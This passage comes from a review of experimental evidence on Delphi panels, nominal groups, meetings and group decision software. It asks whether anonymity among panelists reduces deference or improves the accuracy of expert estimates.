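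Fischer found virtually no difference among the formats. Relying on several people instead of one substantially improved the forecasts, but there was no evidence that the way of combining their opinions mattered much in practice. As in the first RAND experiment, only the discussion groups had to agree, so the formats differed in several ways. This matters less with a null result, though a benefit from anonymity could in principle have canceled a loss from not talking. In a similar experiment by Gough in 1975, on general-knowledge questions, nominal groups did slightly better, but Seaver thought the margin too small to justify Gough's preference for them.

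Dalkey found Delphi helpful on almanac questions, while Gustafson and colleagues did not find it helpful on probabilities, so its value may depend on the type of question. Boje and Murnighan tested this by giving the same people both kinds. They had 324 undergraduates answer four questions. Two, on height and weight, were adapted from the 1973 experiment, and the others asked for the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills that weigh a pound. Some students worked in Delphi groups behind opaque partitions, and assistants copied out each person's estimate and reason for the others to read. Others sat around a table in nominal groups, announced their estimates in turn and discussed them briefly. A third set worked alone, and the researchers combined their answers into artificial groups. Everyone made three estimates, and the group's answer was the mean.

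This time the nominal groups did worst, with significantly larger absolute errors than the Delphi groups or the people working alone. The people working alone were slightly more accurate than the Delphi groups. Neither the type of question nor the size of the group (3, 7 or 11 people) made a significant difference. Over successive estimates, members of the Delphi and nominal groups grew more confident, and their answers shifted toward overestimates.

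Boje and Murnighan come closer than Dalkey to isolating the effect of a face-to-face exchange, because they used the same number of rounds and the same averaging rule for everyone. But their Delphi and nominal groups still differed in both speech and names, and they asked only four questions. They also used means, so a single wild guess at the diameter of Jupiter could distort a small group's answer. The study bears directly on deference, because people in both formats tried to sway their colleagues by mentioning relevant experience, such as an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank. The partitions hid people's faces but didn't prevent these claims to expertise, which Boje and Murnighan suspected raised confidence even when the information was wrong.

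Van de Ven and Delbecq's 1974 comparison often appears alongside these studies, but it did not measure accuracy. They asked groups to write a job description for dormitory counselors, a task without a correct answer. Delphi and nominal groups both produced more ideas than groups that simply talked, and members of the nominal groups were the most satisfied. Seaver objected that the number of ideas and the participants' satisfaction have little to do with the quality of a group's judgment. Delphi and nominal groups both had people write before hearing from others, but only Delphi hid their identities, so the study provides no evidence that anonymity was needed for the extra ideas.

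Some of the disagreement between these experiments may reflect who ran them. Dalkey was one of Delphi's inventors and found in its favor. Delbecq and Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique, and the two studies Delbecq co-wrote favored it. Researchers without an obvious stake in either method, such as Fischer, mostly found small differences or none.

### Adding the features of a meeting step by step

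Seaver ran the most informative of the early experiments because he included a format between Delphi and a nominal group. His participants, mostly graduate students at the University of Southern California, worked in groups of four people who already knew one another. Every group used every format, with a different set of 20 questions for each, so no format could look better just because stronger groups had used it.

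In the Delphi format, participants saw the four estimates without names, could add written comments, and had two chances to revise. In the mixed format, they read their estimates aloud and could give their reasons but not discuss them, and they revised once. The nominal format added open discussion. In the consensus format, they discussed each question until they agreed.

For one set of questions, participants chose between two answers and gave the probability that their choice was right. The table shows scores for the simple average of the four members' probabilities. The scores are converted to the Brier scale, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The last column shows how much closer together the four estimates were at the end than at the beginning.

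| Format | Brier score | Average probability given to the correct answer | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates, before any interaction | 0.22 | 55% | – |
| Delphi | 0.21 | 61% | 25% |
| Mixed (named estimates, no discussion) | 0.22 | 59% | 26% |
| Nominal group | 0.20 | 63% | 27% |
| Consensus | 0.21 | 63% | 53% |

The format made no significant difference to the scores. The comparison between Delphi and the mixed format is the most useful for judging anonymity. Telling participants who had given each estimate, and letting them explain their estimates aloud, changed the score by less than 0.01 and left the amount of convergence almost unchanged. Participants switched to the other answer 20% of the time in the Delphi format and 17% in the mixed one, so there is no sign here that names added pressure to give in. The comparison does not fully isolate anonymity, because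 the Delphi groups also had an additional round and wrote instead of speaking. Only the requirement to agree had a large effect, doubling the reduction in spread without improving the estimates.

Majorities influenced members in every format. When three members chose one answer and the fourth chose the other, the lone dissenter switched about 48% of the time, compared with about 15% for each member of the majority. Some of this is reasonable, since three people are more likely to be right than one. But participants also became overconfident. When all four had independently picked the same answer, they usually raised their probabilities after learning this, as if the agreement were fresh evidence. Seaver checked this with formulas that assumed different degrees of independence among the four opinions, and the best scores came from assuming that they contained almost no independent information.

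This overconfidence hurt the groups on a second set of questions, in which participants estimated percentages and described how uncertain they were. Seaver averaged the distributions within each group. The true value should have fallen in the most extreme 2% of the group's distribution about 2% of the time, but it did so 5% of the time before any interaction and 16% afterward. Interaction significantly lowered the groups' overall scores on these questions, and the kind of interaction again made no significant difference.

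Seaver concluded that a simple average of private first estimates is often good enough without a meeting or a second round. But when asked which format they would want for a real decision, 20 of his participants chose the nominal group, 19 chose consensus, one chose the mixed format and none chose Delphi.

### Meetings, panels and markets

More than thirty years later, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) repeated the comparison in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, adding prediction markets as a third structured method. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to the correct answer, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Participants are anonymous to each other, as in a Delphi panel.

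The researchers expected ordinary meetings to do worst. Armstrong had published an article in 2006 advising forecasters to avoid them, and none of the eight outside experts who gave predictions beforehand expected meetings to beat any of the other methods. The researchers randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and 11 groups used each method. The students answered ten questions by estimating percentages. In one, they estimated the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

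| Method | What participants exchanged | Group's answer | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Unnamed estimates and written comments | Median of private second estimates | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Open discussion | Median of private second estimates | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Unnamed trades, no comments | Final price | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | Open discussion | Agreed answer | 7.21 |

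The ranking was roughly what Graefe and Armstrong had expected, but the overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than the meetings on two of the ten questions and significantly less accurate on none. If the two methods were equally accurate and the questions unrelated, two or more such results would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The nominal groups beat the meetings on one question and lost to them on another, and the markets lost to them on three. Only Delphi significantly improved on a simple average of its members' first estimates.

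If the differences in the table are real, they do not correspond to whether a method was anonymous. Delphi and the market, both anonymous, were 1.45 points apart, while Delphi and the nominal groups, which were not anonymous, differed by only 0.3. The nominal groups achieved about four-fifths of Delphi's advantage over ordinary meetings. Delphi and the nominal groups both collected private estimates before and after the exchange and used the median instead of a negotiated answer. These shared features seem to explain the results better than anonymity does, and the IDEA protocol uses a similar sequence.

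The market had other handicaps. Traders had no way to explain their trades, and many found the system difficult to use. The researchers also paid traders for their individual results but paid the other students for their group's accuracy.

Afterward, participants rated the nominal groups the most satisfying and the markets the least, with meetings ahead of Delphi on most points. But the Delphi participants felt freer to contribute than those in the meetings did. They also had the most confidence in their group's answers, while the people in the meetings had the least. Graefe and Armstrong suspected that some people in the meetings had felt pressure to hold back, even though they were fellow students with no authority over one another.

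That lack of authority is a serious limitation of the earlier experiments as well, since groups of students rarely include a senior or eminent colleague to defer to. Graefe and Armstrong acknowledged that this favored the meetings, and expected meetings to do worse in a workplace with a hierarchy. Their questions also drew on general knowledge that the students largely shared, so the students had little to teach each other. Exchanging information and knowing whose information to trust should both be much more useful in a panel where one member knows local rents and another knows traffic patterns.

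It is also unclear how well almanac questions substitute for forecasts. In *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, Brockhoff pointed out that much of the supposed evidence on group forecasting came from people answering factual questions. An earlier study had shown that answers to the two kinds of question have distributions of the same general shape, but he noted that no one had checked whether the distributions also had similar centers and spreads. The tasks used by Campbell (economic indices) and Fischer (college grades) are closer to what expert panels do, but the two experiments gave opposite impressions of how much the format matters.

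## What reviews of the Delphi literature conclude

Several reviewers have assessed the Delphi experiments as a whole since the 1970s, and they disagree about how well Delphi works. They have had even more trouble determining what anonymity contributes, because most of the available studies changed several things at once.

### Sackman's attack and the reply

The harshest review came from RAND, where Delphi was developed. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) looked at about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had shown experimentally that it worked.

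Sackman objected that anonymity leaves nobody responsible for the results. Panelists can blame unnamed others for findings they dislike, the director can present the results as the panel's opinion and not his own, and the client can deny any involvement. Sackman called this "circular buck-passing". He also expected unaccountable panels to portray their own fields favorably, because directors tend to recruit colleagues and acquaintances who want the field to look important. In one study of multinational computer systems, the researchers admitted that their 56 panelists probably had this bias.

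Sackman thought that panelists often gave snap judgments. When Bell Canada asked him to join a panel on future communication services in the home, he timed himself on the 207 questions, which the director thought should take no more than an hour. He finished in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds per question, and told the director he had no confidence in such answers. His objection was plausible but untested, because he had no comparison between anonymous panelists and named ones, who might have rushed just as much.

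It also applies mainly to publishing estimates without names. Organizers can hide names while the panel is working and still hold panelists to account, for instance by recording each person's answers and scoring them once the truth is known. They could also publish the names afterward, though this would expose panelists to some outside pressure.

Delphi's supporters were angry. OBrien (1978) recounts in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* that Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, though he accepted that many other criticisms of Delphi were fair. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975. One contributor, Peter Goldschmidt, agreed that researchers had run many Delphi studies badly, but argued that the method was not at fault.

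Linstone and Turoff, who edited a handbook on Delphi published the same year, viewed anonymity much more favorably. They wrote that anonymity and the absence of a committee stimulate reflection and imagination. On this view, the freedom that Sackman thought would make panelists careless would make them more thoughtful. Anonymity could easily have both effects, because a panelist who never has to defend her answer can report an unpopular figure that she believes or a figure she has hardly thought about. Neither Sackman nor Linstone and Turoff had measured which happens more often.

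Linstone and Turoff also defined Delphi broadly, as a way of structuring a group's communication with "some degree of anonymity", and called it more an art than a science. By that standard, a Delphi study can succeed by helping people think through a problem, even if their forecasts are wrong. This is a reasonable defense of Delphi as an exercise, but it gives no reason to expect accurate estimates from anonymous rounds. They also conceded much of what Sackman had said about practice, and their handbook ends with Linstone's checklist of eight pitfalls, including illusory expertise, sloppy execution, overselling and deception.

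### A count of studies on anonymity alone

OBrien looked for evidence on anonymity by itself and found 19 studies, conducted between 1936 and 1974, that compared anonymous questionnaire answers with answers from people who had identified themselves. Thirteen found no difference, and most of the researchers who did find one thought it too small to matter in practice. A later experiment with mail surveys also found no effect. OBrien concluded that research did not support the common view that a lack of anonymity biases answers.

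His count is less reassuring than it looks. If anonymity never made any difference and each study ran a single test at the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 19 studies would find a difference by chance. Six found one, which is far more, although studies that tested many questions separately had more chances of a false positive. Some of the other 13 may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

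The more serious problem is that the 19 studies examined anonymity from the researcher, whereas Delphi hides panelists' names from their colleagues. People who sign an ordinary questionnaire don't see anyone else's answers, so they have nobody to defer to. The studies are therefore poor evidence on whether hiding names from colleagues reduces deference.

O'Brien also argued that Delphi fails to reduce the social and psychological distortions of meetings. He cited studies in which panelists' behavior still varied with their confidence, optimism or need for affection. These studies show that personality affects behavior in a Delphi panel, but showing that it does so as much as in a meeting would require measuring its effect in both.

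One study he describes, by Van Gigch and Hommes, came closer. They watched counselors and psychologists in California's prison system meet to agree on sentencing recommendations, and saw that differences in status and tone of voice influenced the discussion. They reported that Delphi removed these influences, but they preferred a modified meeting for such cases because the panelists' opinions were too fixed for further rounds to help. There was no correct recommendation to compare with the panel's, so the study can't show whether removing the influence of status improved judgment.

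Sackman and O'Brien both doubted that Delphi needed experts. In one study that O'Brien cites, 26 experts in fields such as communications and consumer behavior gave much the same forecasts about home communication services as 25 housewives. If experts knew no more than other people, a panel would lose very little by hiding its members' identities. But two groups can give similar answers because both are guessing, so their agreement does not show that either was right.

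### Shared information or pressure from the median

Members of a Delphi panel usually agree more at the end than at the beginning. Sackman called this consensus "specious" and compared it to an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move. People judging alone gave very different estimates of how far it moved. Once they heard one another's estimates, groups of two or three settled on a common figure within a few rounds, although the light had not moved.

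Sackman's other example was a 1938 study by McGregor, who asked 246 people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party. Before they saw any membership figures, the middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave them past figures that were five times too high, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000, far above the actual membership of about 35,000.

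In both experiments, people with little knowledge quickly converged on whatever number they heard, but not necessarily because they were giving in to pressure. Sherif's participants may have thought the others could see the light better. McGregor's had no reason to doubt the figures he gave them, so it was sensible to use them.

Fred Woudenberg reviewed Delphi's use for quantitative estimates in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991). He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, or that panels reach consensus because information spreads among their members. He inferred from the data that consensus probably comes mainly from pressure to conform, which panelists feel when they see the group's answer.

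Dalkey's experiments give this some support. Written reasons did not make panelists more accurate, as they should have if panelists were converging because they had learned from one another. According to Sackman, feedback with reasons also produced no more agreement than statistics alone.

A panelist who learns that her estimate is far above the median has some reason to think it was too high, even if nobody explains why. Dalkey's panels probably moved too far toward the median, but this doesn't tell us whether they felt pressure or overestimated how much the others knew. Either could also explain the results of three studies in OBrien's review, in which researchers gave panelists false first-round results and the average answer moved toward the false figure.

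Sackman also described pressures to conform that anonymity does not reduce. In many Delphi studies, only people with unusual answers have to justify them, so moving toward the middle saves work. By the third or fourth round, he argued, even stubborn panelists may give in to spare everyone another questionnaire. Organizers could reduce these pressures by asking every panelist for reasons and fixing the number of rounds in advance.

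A panel of experts who are willing to give way can appear to agree much more than a panel of stubborn experts who know just as much, which can make it look more certain than its knowledge justifies. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi*, used simulated surveys to test what influences nine measures of consensus. They rated each influence from 0 (no effect on the measure) to 1 (the measure depends on it completely). The number of questions scored below 0.03, while the experts' stubbornness or flexibility scored between 0.2 and 0.5 for most of the measures.

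### Rowe and Wright's tallies

Groups often do worse than their members' combined knowledge would allow, a shortfall psychologists call "process loss". Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi*, asked whether Delphi prevents it. They found that laboratory versions of Delphi differed from the original idea in important ways, including the panelists' level of expertise, and that these differences made the experiments hard to interpret.

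Eight years later, Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the studies in which each method had performed better. In their review, a "statistical group" is a set of people who answer without any contact with one another and whose answers a researcher then combines. An "interacting group" is one that holds an ordinary discussion.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi ahead | Delphi behind | Ties | Main differences from Delphi |
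|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 | 2 | 2 | No feedback or revision |
| Interacting groups | 5 | 1 | 2 | Members talk, know who said what and often have to agree |
| Other structured groups | No consistent advantage | | | Varies; in nominal groups, members talk and know who said what |

Delphi's advantage over statistical groups is unlikely to be luck. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, excluding ties, would occur only about 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi does better than a meeting is much weaker, since a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, again excluding ties, would occur about 22% of the time. However, the comparison with meetings matters more for deference.

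Counting wins also ignores how large they were. Suppose Delphi's errors are 1% smaller than a meeting's in five experiments and 20% larger in a sixth. Delphi wins by 5 to 1, but its errors are 2.5% larger on average. A better method is to estimate the size of the difference in each study and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. This is hard when researchers measure different things. Some studies in OBrien's review measured the accuracy of estimates, while others measured the number of ideas a group produced or how readily people accepted its solution.

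Counting also gives a weak study the same vote as a strong one. Dalkey's experiment with ten graduate students would count as much as Boje and Murnighan's with 324 undergraduates. Campbell's study of economic forecasts, a favorite of Delphi's supporters, would be a clear win. But Sackman pointed out that its meetings had no leader, had to spend a fixed time on each index and had to poll their members openly, whether or not they wanted to. He thought these rules broke most of the principles of good group work. (Dalkey had described the same groups as free to choose their own method.)

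Reviewers can disagree about which method did better in a study. In 1970, Farquhar compared Delphi with face-to-face groups on a software estimation task. Sackman reported that the face-to-face groups did substantially better, while O'Brien reported that the difference was not statistically significant. One reviewer would therefore record a loss for Delphi and the other a tie, which matters in a tally of only eight studies.

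None of these tallies isolates the effect of anonymity. Members of a statistical group have no contact, so nobody knows who gave which answer, just as in a Delphi panel. Delphi's 12 wins over statistical groups must therefore come from something else, most likely feedback and the chance to revise. Anonymity is only one of several differences that could explain Delphi's advantage over interacting groups. Nominal groups are a closer comparison because they also collect private estimates, and Delphi has no advantage over them. Anonymity may add little once people can answer privately, or it may help but nominal groups make up for its absence by letting people talk.

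Rowe and Wright thought, with good reason, that a Delphi study run to ideal specifications might do better than the laboratory versions, since the students in most of the experiments had little expertise to share. But the meetings in these experiments were not ideal either. Sackman objected that Dalkey had chosen each meeting's leader at random, even though a leader's skill greatly affects how well a group works. Better experiments might improve the results of both methods, and nobody knows which would improve more.

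### What later reviewers still lacked

Rowe and Wright's article went through four expert reviewers and three rounds of revision before the journal invited Ayton, Ferrell and Stewart to comment on it. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999) identifies two main weaknesses in the research. Few studies had checked Delphi's accuracy, and those that did often failed to report the conditions under which the panel worked. If a researcher doesn't report whether panelists knew each other or exactly what they saw between rounds, later reviewers can't tell which part of the procedure helped.

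Rowe and Wright recommended that researchers study how panelists change their minds rather than whether Delphi beats other methods. This is a better way to learn about anonymity, because opposite effects can cancel out in a panel's final score. For example, a panel may do no better overall because some members resisted a mistaken colleague while others ignored a well-informed one.

More than twenty years later, in 2021, Hanea and colleagues wrote that they knew of no well-powered experiment comparing the main protocols, IDEA, SHELF and the Classical Model, although organizers had used the three in more than a hundred commissioned projects. One of the few comparisons they could cite involved a single panel of three experts. The estimate the panel agreed on under SHELF was better than any member's first estimate, but with one panel this small, that could easily be luck.

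A "well-powered" study is large enough to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose one kind of panel is more accurate than another by half a standard deviation, that is, half the typical spread in accuracy between panels. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 64 panels of each kind, or 640 experts at five per panel. With only 11 panels of each kind, as Graefe and Armstrong had in their study of students, the chance would be about 20%. Researchers would need fewer panels if every panel tried both methods, as Seaver's groups did, but experts willing to do everything twice are hard to find.

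Hanea and colleagues list 19 open research questions, including how much interaction makes experts' estimates too dependent on one another, how facilitators affect a group and whether panels should meet in person or remotely. None of the questions is about whether it matters if panelists can see who gave each estimate. An experiment that kept the discussion the same and changed only the labels on the estimates would be much cheaper than a comparison of whole protocols, and would test deference more directly.

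Recent work on Delphi in health research has mostly concerned how researchers find consensus. Schifano and a co-author reviewed the methods they use and suggested ways to make the studies more comparable. These studies usually measure consensus as the percentage of panelists who agree with a statement. That percentage can rise because panelists have learned something or because they have given in. Most of the statements have no known correct answer, so researchers can't use accuracy to tell which happened.

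## Experiments that changed anonymity and little else

Psychologists and information-systems researchers have come closer than Delphi researchers to isolating the effect of anonymity. In their experiments, two sets of people do the same task under similar conditions, but only one set can tell who gave which answer. None of these experiments used a Delphi panel, and most of the participants were students who barely knew each other.

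### Judging lines in public and in private

In Asch's conformity experiments, participants said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who judged alone hardly ever made a mistake. Each group session had only one real participant. The others were Asch's confederates, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all announced the same wrong answer before the real participant's turn. Asch described the confederates as "a group of equals", so his experiment measured how often people give in to a majority, not whether they defer to someone senior.

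The effect is still large. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with about 200 students in Bern. When the five confederates gave a wrong answer, participants also answered wrongly 33% of the time, or 25% if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The confederates swayed political opinions too. When they all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when they all said the opposite. Even so, most answers in these experiments are independent. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how psychologists present such results, points out that Asch's participants resisted the majority about 68% of the time.

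Everyone in Bern answered aloud, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from having an audience. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) tested this with 101 students at New York University. In the face-to-face condition, each participant heard three confederates answer aloud. In the anonymous condition, four real participants sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed one another's choices. The experimenters controlled the lights and had told each participant that they were "Subject No. 3".

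Participants judged one series of lines while looking at them and another from memory. Some also wrote down their own answer before learning the others' answers. The table shows the average number of errors that matched the majority's, out of a possible 24 across both series.

| What participants did first | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote their answer on a pad and later wiped it clean | – | 3.90 |
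| Wrote their answer on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote their answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Nothing, but could win a prize as a group | – | 12.47 |

When participants wrote nothing down, anonymity reduced these errors by only 16%. Since Asch's participants averaged less than one error when they judged alone, most of the conformity seems to have remained. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to informational influence. Three people who agree are usually right, so participants had reason to follow them even when answering anonymously.

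Deutsch and Gerard reported that a difference as large as that between 7.08 and 5.92 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. That is hard to believe with 13 people in each condition. Even if every participant had been equally likely to conform on every trial, chance would produce a gap this large about 17% of the time, and real people vary more than that, which makes such a gap more likely. Errors were lower under anonymity in all three comparisons, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

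The experiment could also have understated the effect of anonymity. Many participants did not realize that the others couldn't identify them, because the experimenters never explicitly said so. But the partitions and buttons removed voices and facial expressions as well as names, so anonymity may not be the only cause of the reduction.

Writing an answer down first made much more difference than anonymity. When participants met face to face, writing it on an unsigned sheet reduced errors by 76%. This is encouraging for nominal groups and IDEA panels, which start with private written answers, but the majority was wrong on every scored trial, so participants did better by sticking to their first answer. In a real panel, colleagues are often right, and sticking to a first answer could make estimates worse.

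The signed sheet most closely matches Delphi and IDEA, where only the organizers know who gave each answer. With signed sheets, anonymity reduced errors by 45%, from 2.52 to 1.38, though few errors were left to prevent.

A group prize increased conformity even though participants were anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard promised Broadway tickets to the five most accurate of 20 groups and counted every member's mistakes against the group, so following the majority into an error hurt the whole group's chances. Participants who could win tickets made more than twice as many of these errors as other anonymous participants, and seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. They may also have assumed that the others were trying harder and were more likely to be right.

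### The same software with and without names

From the 1980s, group decision support systems let people in a meeting type comments to each other. Researchers could then vary anonymity more cleanly, by keeping the room, the task and the software the same and changing only whether a name appeared beside each comment.

*Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) combined the results of 12 such experiments, which had 1,432 participants in 332 groups. The table shows the average correlation between anonymity and each outcome. A positive number means anonymous groups had more of that outcome. By convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large.

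| Outcome | Studies | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 | 0.13 to 0.82 |
| Comments of all kinds | 9 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.37 |
| Original solutions | 10 | 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.20 |
| Satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 | −0.26 to 0.13 |
| Decision quality | 8 | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.12 |
| Participants' ratings of effectiveness | 3 | −0.28 | −0.81 to 0.26 |

Anonymous groups wrote somewhat more and criticized much more, but there is no sign that they made better decisions.

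### Participation

In one of the 12 experiments, Connolly, Jessup and Valacich planted a confederate in each group who typed either supportive or critical comments (*Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, 1990). Anonymous groups with a critical confederate produced the most comments and the most original solutions. Named groups with a supportive confederate produced the fewest, but were the most satisfied and thought they had been the most effective. The average quality of the solutions did not differ. Participants' impressions of how well a format works are therefore a poor guide to what it produces, which is a reason not to give too much weight to Delphi's unpopularity among Seaver's participants.

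Anonymity can increase the number of comments without producing more original solutions. In *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* (1990), Jessup, Connolly and Galegher found that anonymous members commented more and were more likely to build on other people's ideas. Postmes and Lea put anonymity's correlation in this experiment at 0.66 with the number of comments, but at −0.05 with original solutions.

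Nearly all the data came from business students and undergraduates. The exception was *Experiments in group decision making, 3*, in which Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson (1989) compared real names with pen names among middle managers. They thought software offering some form of anonymity could be helpful. Postmes and Lea report a correlation of only 0.13 between anonymity and the number of comments, in an experiment with just 12 groups.

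Pen names, like IDEA's codenames, let readers tell which comments came from the same person. In an experiment that Postmes and Lea describe, Cooper and colleagues labelled comments with a terminal number in some groups and left them unlabelled in others. The groups without labels produced more original solutions, with a correlation of 0.37. Postmes and Lea suggest that being able to tell contributors apart may matter more than knowing their names. If so, a codename gives less protection than the unlabelled comments in a typical Delphi summary, but the evidence is a single experiment on generating ideas.

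Knowing who else is taking part may also matter. Kahai, Avolio and Sosik (1995), in *Meeting Impacts of Two Types of EMS Anonymity and Initial Difference*, had groups of four students discuss AIDS policy for 20 minutes by typing. Some groups saw a name on every comment. Others had met the other members of their group but could not tell who wrote what. The rest did not know who was in their group, which was possible because two groups always used the room at once.

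The researchers measured participation by how much each group typed. The table compares the two anonymous arrangements with the named groups. Positive numbers mean the anonymous groups typed more.

| What the software hid | Members agreed at the start | Members disagreed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote each comment | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Who wrote each comment and who was in the group | −0.04 | 0.52 |

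When members disagreed, hiding only who wrote each comment made people type less, but hiding who was in the group as well made them type more. Kahai and colleagues suggested that people who had met their group but couldn't tell who was criticizing them became more aware of the group as a whole and more worried about its judgment.

An IDEA panel with an introductory meeting and codenames resembles the first arrangement, while a Delphi panel whose members never learn who else is on it resembles the second. If the result applies to these panels, IDEA's kind of anonymity could discourage people from contributing when the panel is divided, which is when their arguments are most useful. The evidence is thin because only 30 groups disagreed at the start. With so few, even an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant.

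In a later journal article, *Effects of source and participant anonymity and difference in initial opinions*, Kahai, Avolio and Sosik (1998) again found that the effect on participation depended on the kind of anonymity and on whether members had disagreed at the start. Changes in how inhibited people felt did not account for the effect, which casts further doubt on inhibition as the explanation. They suggested that anonymity may instead help people concentrate on the task by drawing their attention away from one another. This benefit differs from the one Delphi's designers had in mind, and it does not require anyone to have been afraid of a colleague.

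### Criticism

The correlation of 0.51 between anonymity and critical remarks is the largest in Postmes and Lea's analysis, but it varied widely between experiments. It averaged 0.68 where participants could see each other and 0.19 where they could not. Jessup and Tansik tested both arrangements in one experiment. Anonymous participants were more critical than named ones when they sat close together, but less critical when they were spread out and could not see each other.

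Delphi panelists usually answer from their own desks, so their situation is closer to the second arrangement. Hiding their names may not bring out the criticism an organizer expects.

None of the experiments recorded what people were criticizing, and Postmes and Lea suspected that some of the remarks were complaints about the software. In the three experiments that measured both criticism and perceived effectiveness, groups that were more critical also rated the system as less effective, with a correlation of −0.97. Three experiments are far too few to establish what the criticism was about, but a count of critical remarks clearly can't be treated as a count of errors the group caught.

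### Influence

Anonymity can encourage dissenters to speak without making them more influential. McLeod, Baron and colleagues (1997), in *The Eyes Have It*, gave groups an investment decision that required members to pool facts only some of them had. People with a minority opinion argued for it most often when they typed anonymously, but their arguments had the most influence, on both the group's decision and members' private opinions, when everyone met face to face.

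Some of that influence may have come from speaking instead of typing. Postmes and Lea's figures for the anonymous and named software groups allow a cleaner comparison of what people wrote. Anonymity correlated 0.50 with the number of minority arguments, 0.79 with the number of critical remarks against the minority, and 0.01 with decision quality. A junior expert who voices her doubts under a codename may therefore face more criticism than she would under her own name.

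Members of anonymous groups also have fewer ways to persuade each other. *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000) reports that anonymous groups compensated by making their messages more persuasive and working harder to manage the discussion. Members also found ways to label each other, which suggests that people want to know which arguments come from the same person. In the experiment, anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus.

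People can still influence one another when they are anonymous. Franzen and Mader describe a 1955 study by Crutchfield in which participants answered anonymously. Of those who answered alone, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who thought others agreed. The study had no named condition, so it can't show whether names would have made the influence stronger.

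Anonymity may sometimes even increase influence. In *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) tested the idea that people who cannot see individual differences identify more with their group and follow its norms more closely. They primed groups to value either efficiency or helping others, and the anonymous groups' solutions reflected the primed value. This fits Deutsch and Gerard's result when they offered a group prize. It also suggests a risk for panels whose members share a strong professional identity, such as epidemiologists who all know what their field expects them to say.

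### Decision quality

The average correlation between anonymity and decision quality was −0.02, and the eight results ranged from −0.27 to 0.16. The confidence interval makes a large effect in either direction unlikely, but it is consistent with a change of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. A benefit of that size would be worthwhile because hiding names takes very little effort.

Pinsonneault and Heppel (1997), in *Anonymity in Group Support Systems Research*, called the evidence on anonymity inconclusive, though other reviewers had thought its effects generally positive. Postmes and Lea predicted from their own theory that anonymity would not reliably improve decisions, and the result matched that prediction. They also predicted that it would not increase criticism, but reported that it did.

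Earlier meta-analyses had found that groups using this kind of software made better decisions than groups without it, and designers tended to credit anonymity. Postmes and Lea found that hiding names made no difference by itself, so they thought the benefit probably came from the structure of the meetings or from letting everyone type at once. Graefe and Armstrong's comparison of Delphi with nominal groups is consistent with this explanation.

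But anonymity had little to correct in these experiments. As in the earlier student experiments, the groups had no bosses or eminent members, and they met for no more than about 40 minutes. Kahai and colleagues expected stronger effects in organizations, where people differ in rank.

### Which results had a true answer

Only the line-judging experiments clearly compared individual answers with a known truth. Kahai and colleagues asked about policy and measured participation, satisfaction and agreement. Connolly and colleagues assessed how good and how unusual the solutions were, which is a matter of judgment. Of the eight results on decision quality, two concern the quality of suggestions and another that of a written report, so we can learn little from their average about whether anonymity makes numerical estimates more accurate.

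Seaver compared Delphi with named estimates on questions with known answers, but the procedures differed in more than anonymity. A trial could isolate anonymity better by borrowing Deutsch and Gerard's method of controlling what everyone sees. Researchers would collect one panel's estimates and reasons and show them to new experts, only half of whom would see the names. They would then score the new experts' revised estimates.

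Since everyone would see the same feedback, each expert would count as a separate observation, and about 128 experts would give the same statistical power as the 640 needed to compare whole panels of five. Researchers could choose some questions on which the most eminent panelist had been badly wrong and others on which she alone had been right. Comparing the two sets would show how often names lead people to follow a mistaken authority and how often they help people recognize someone who knows the answer.

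## Why anonymous panelists still change their answers

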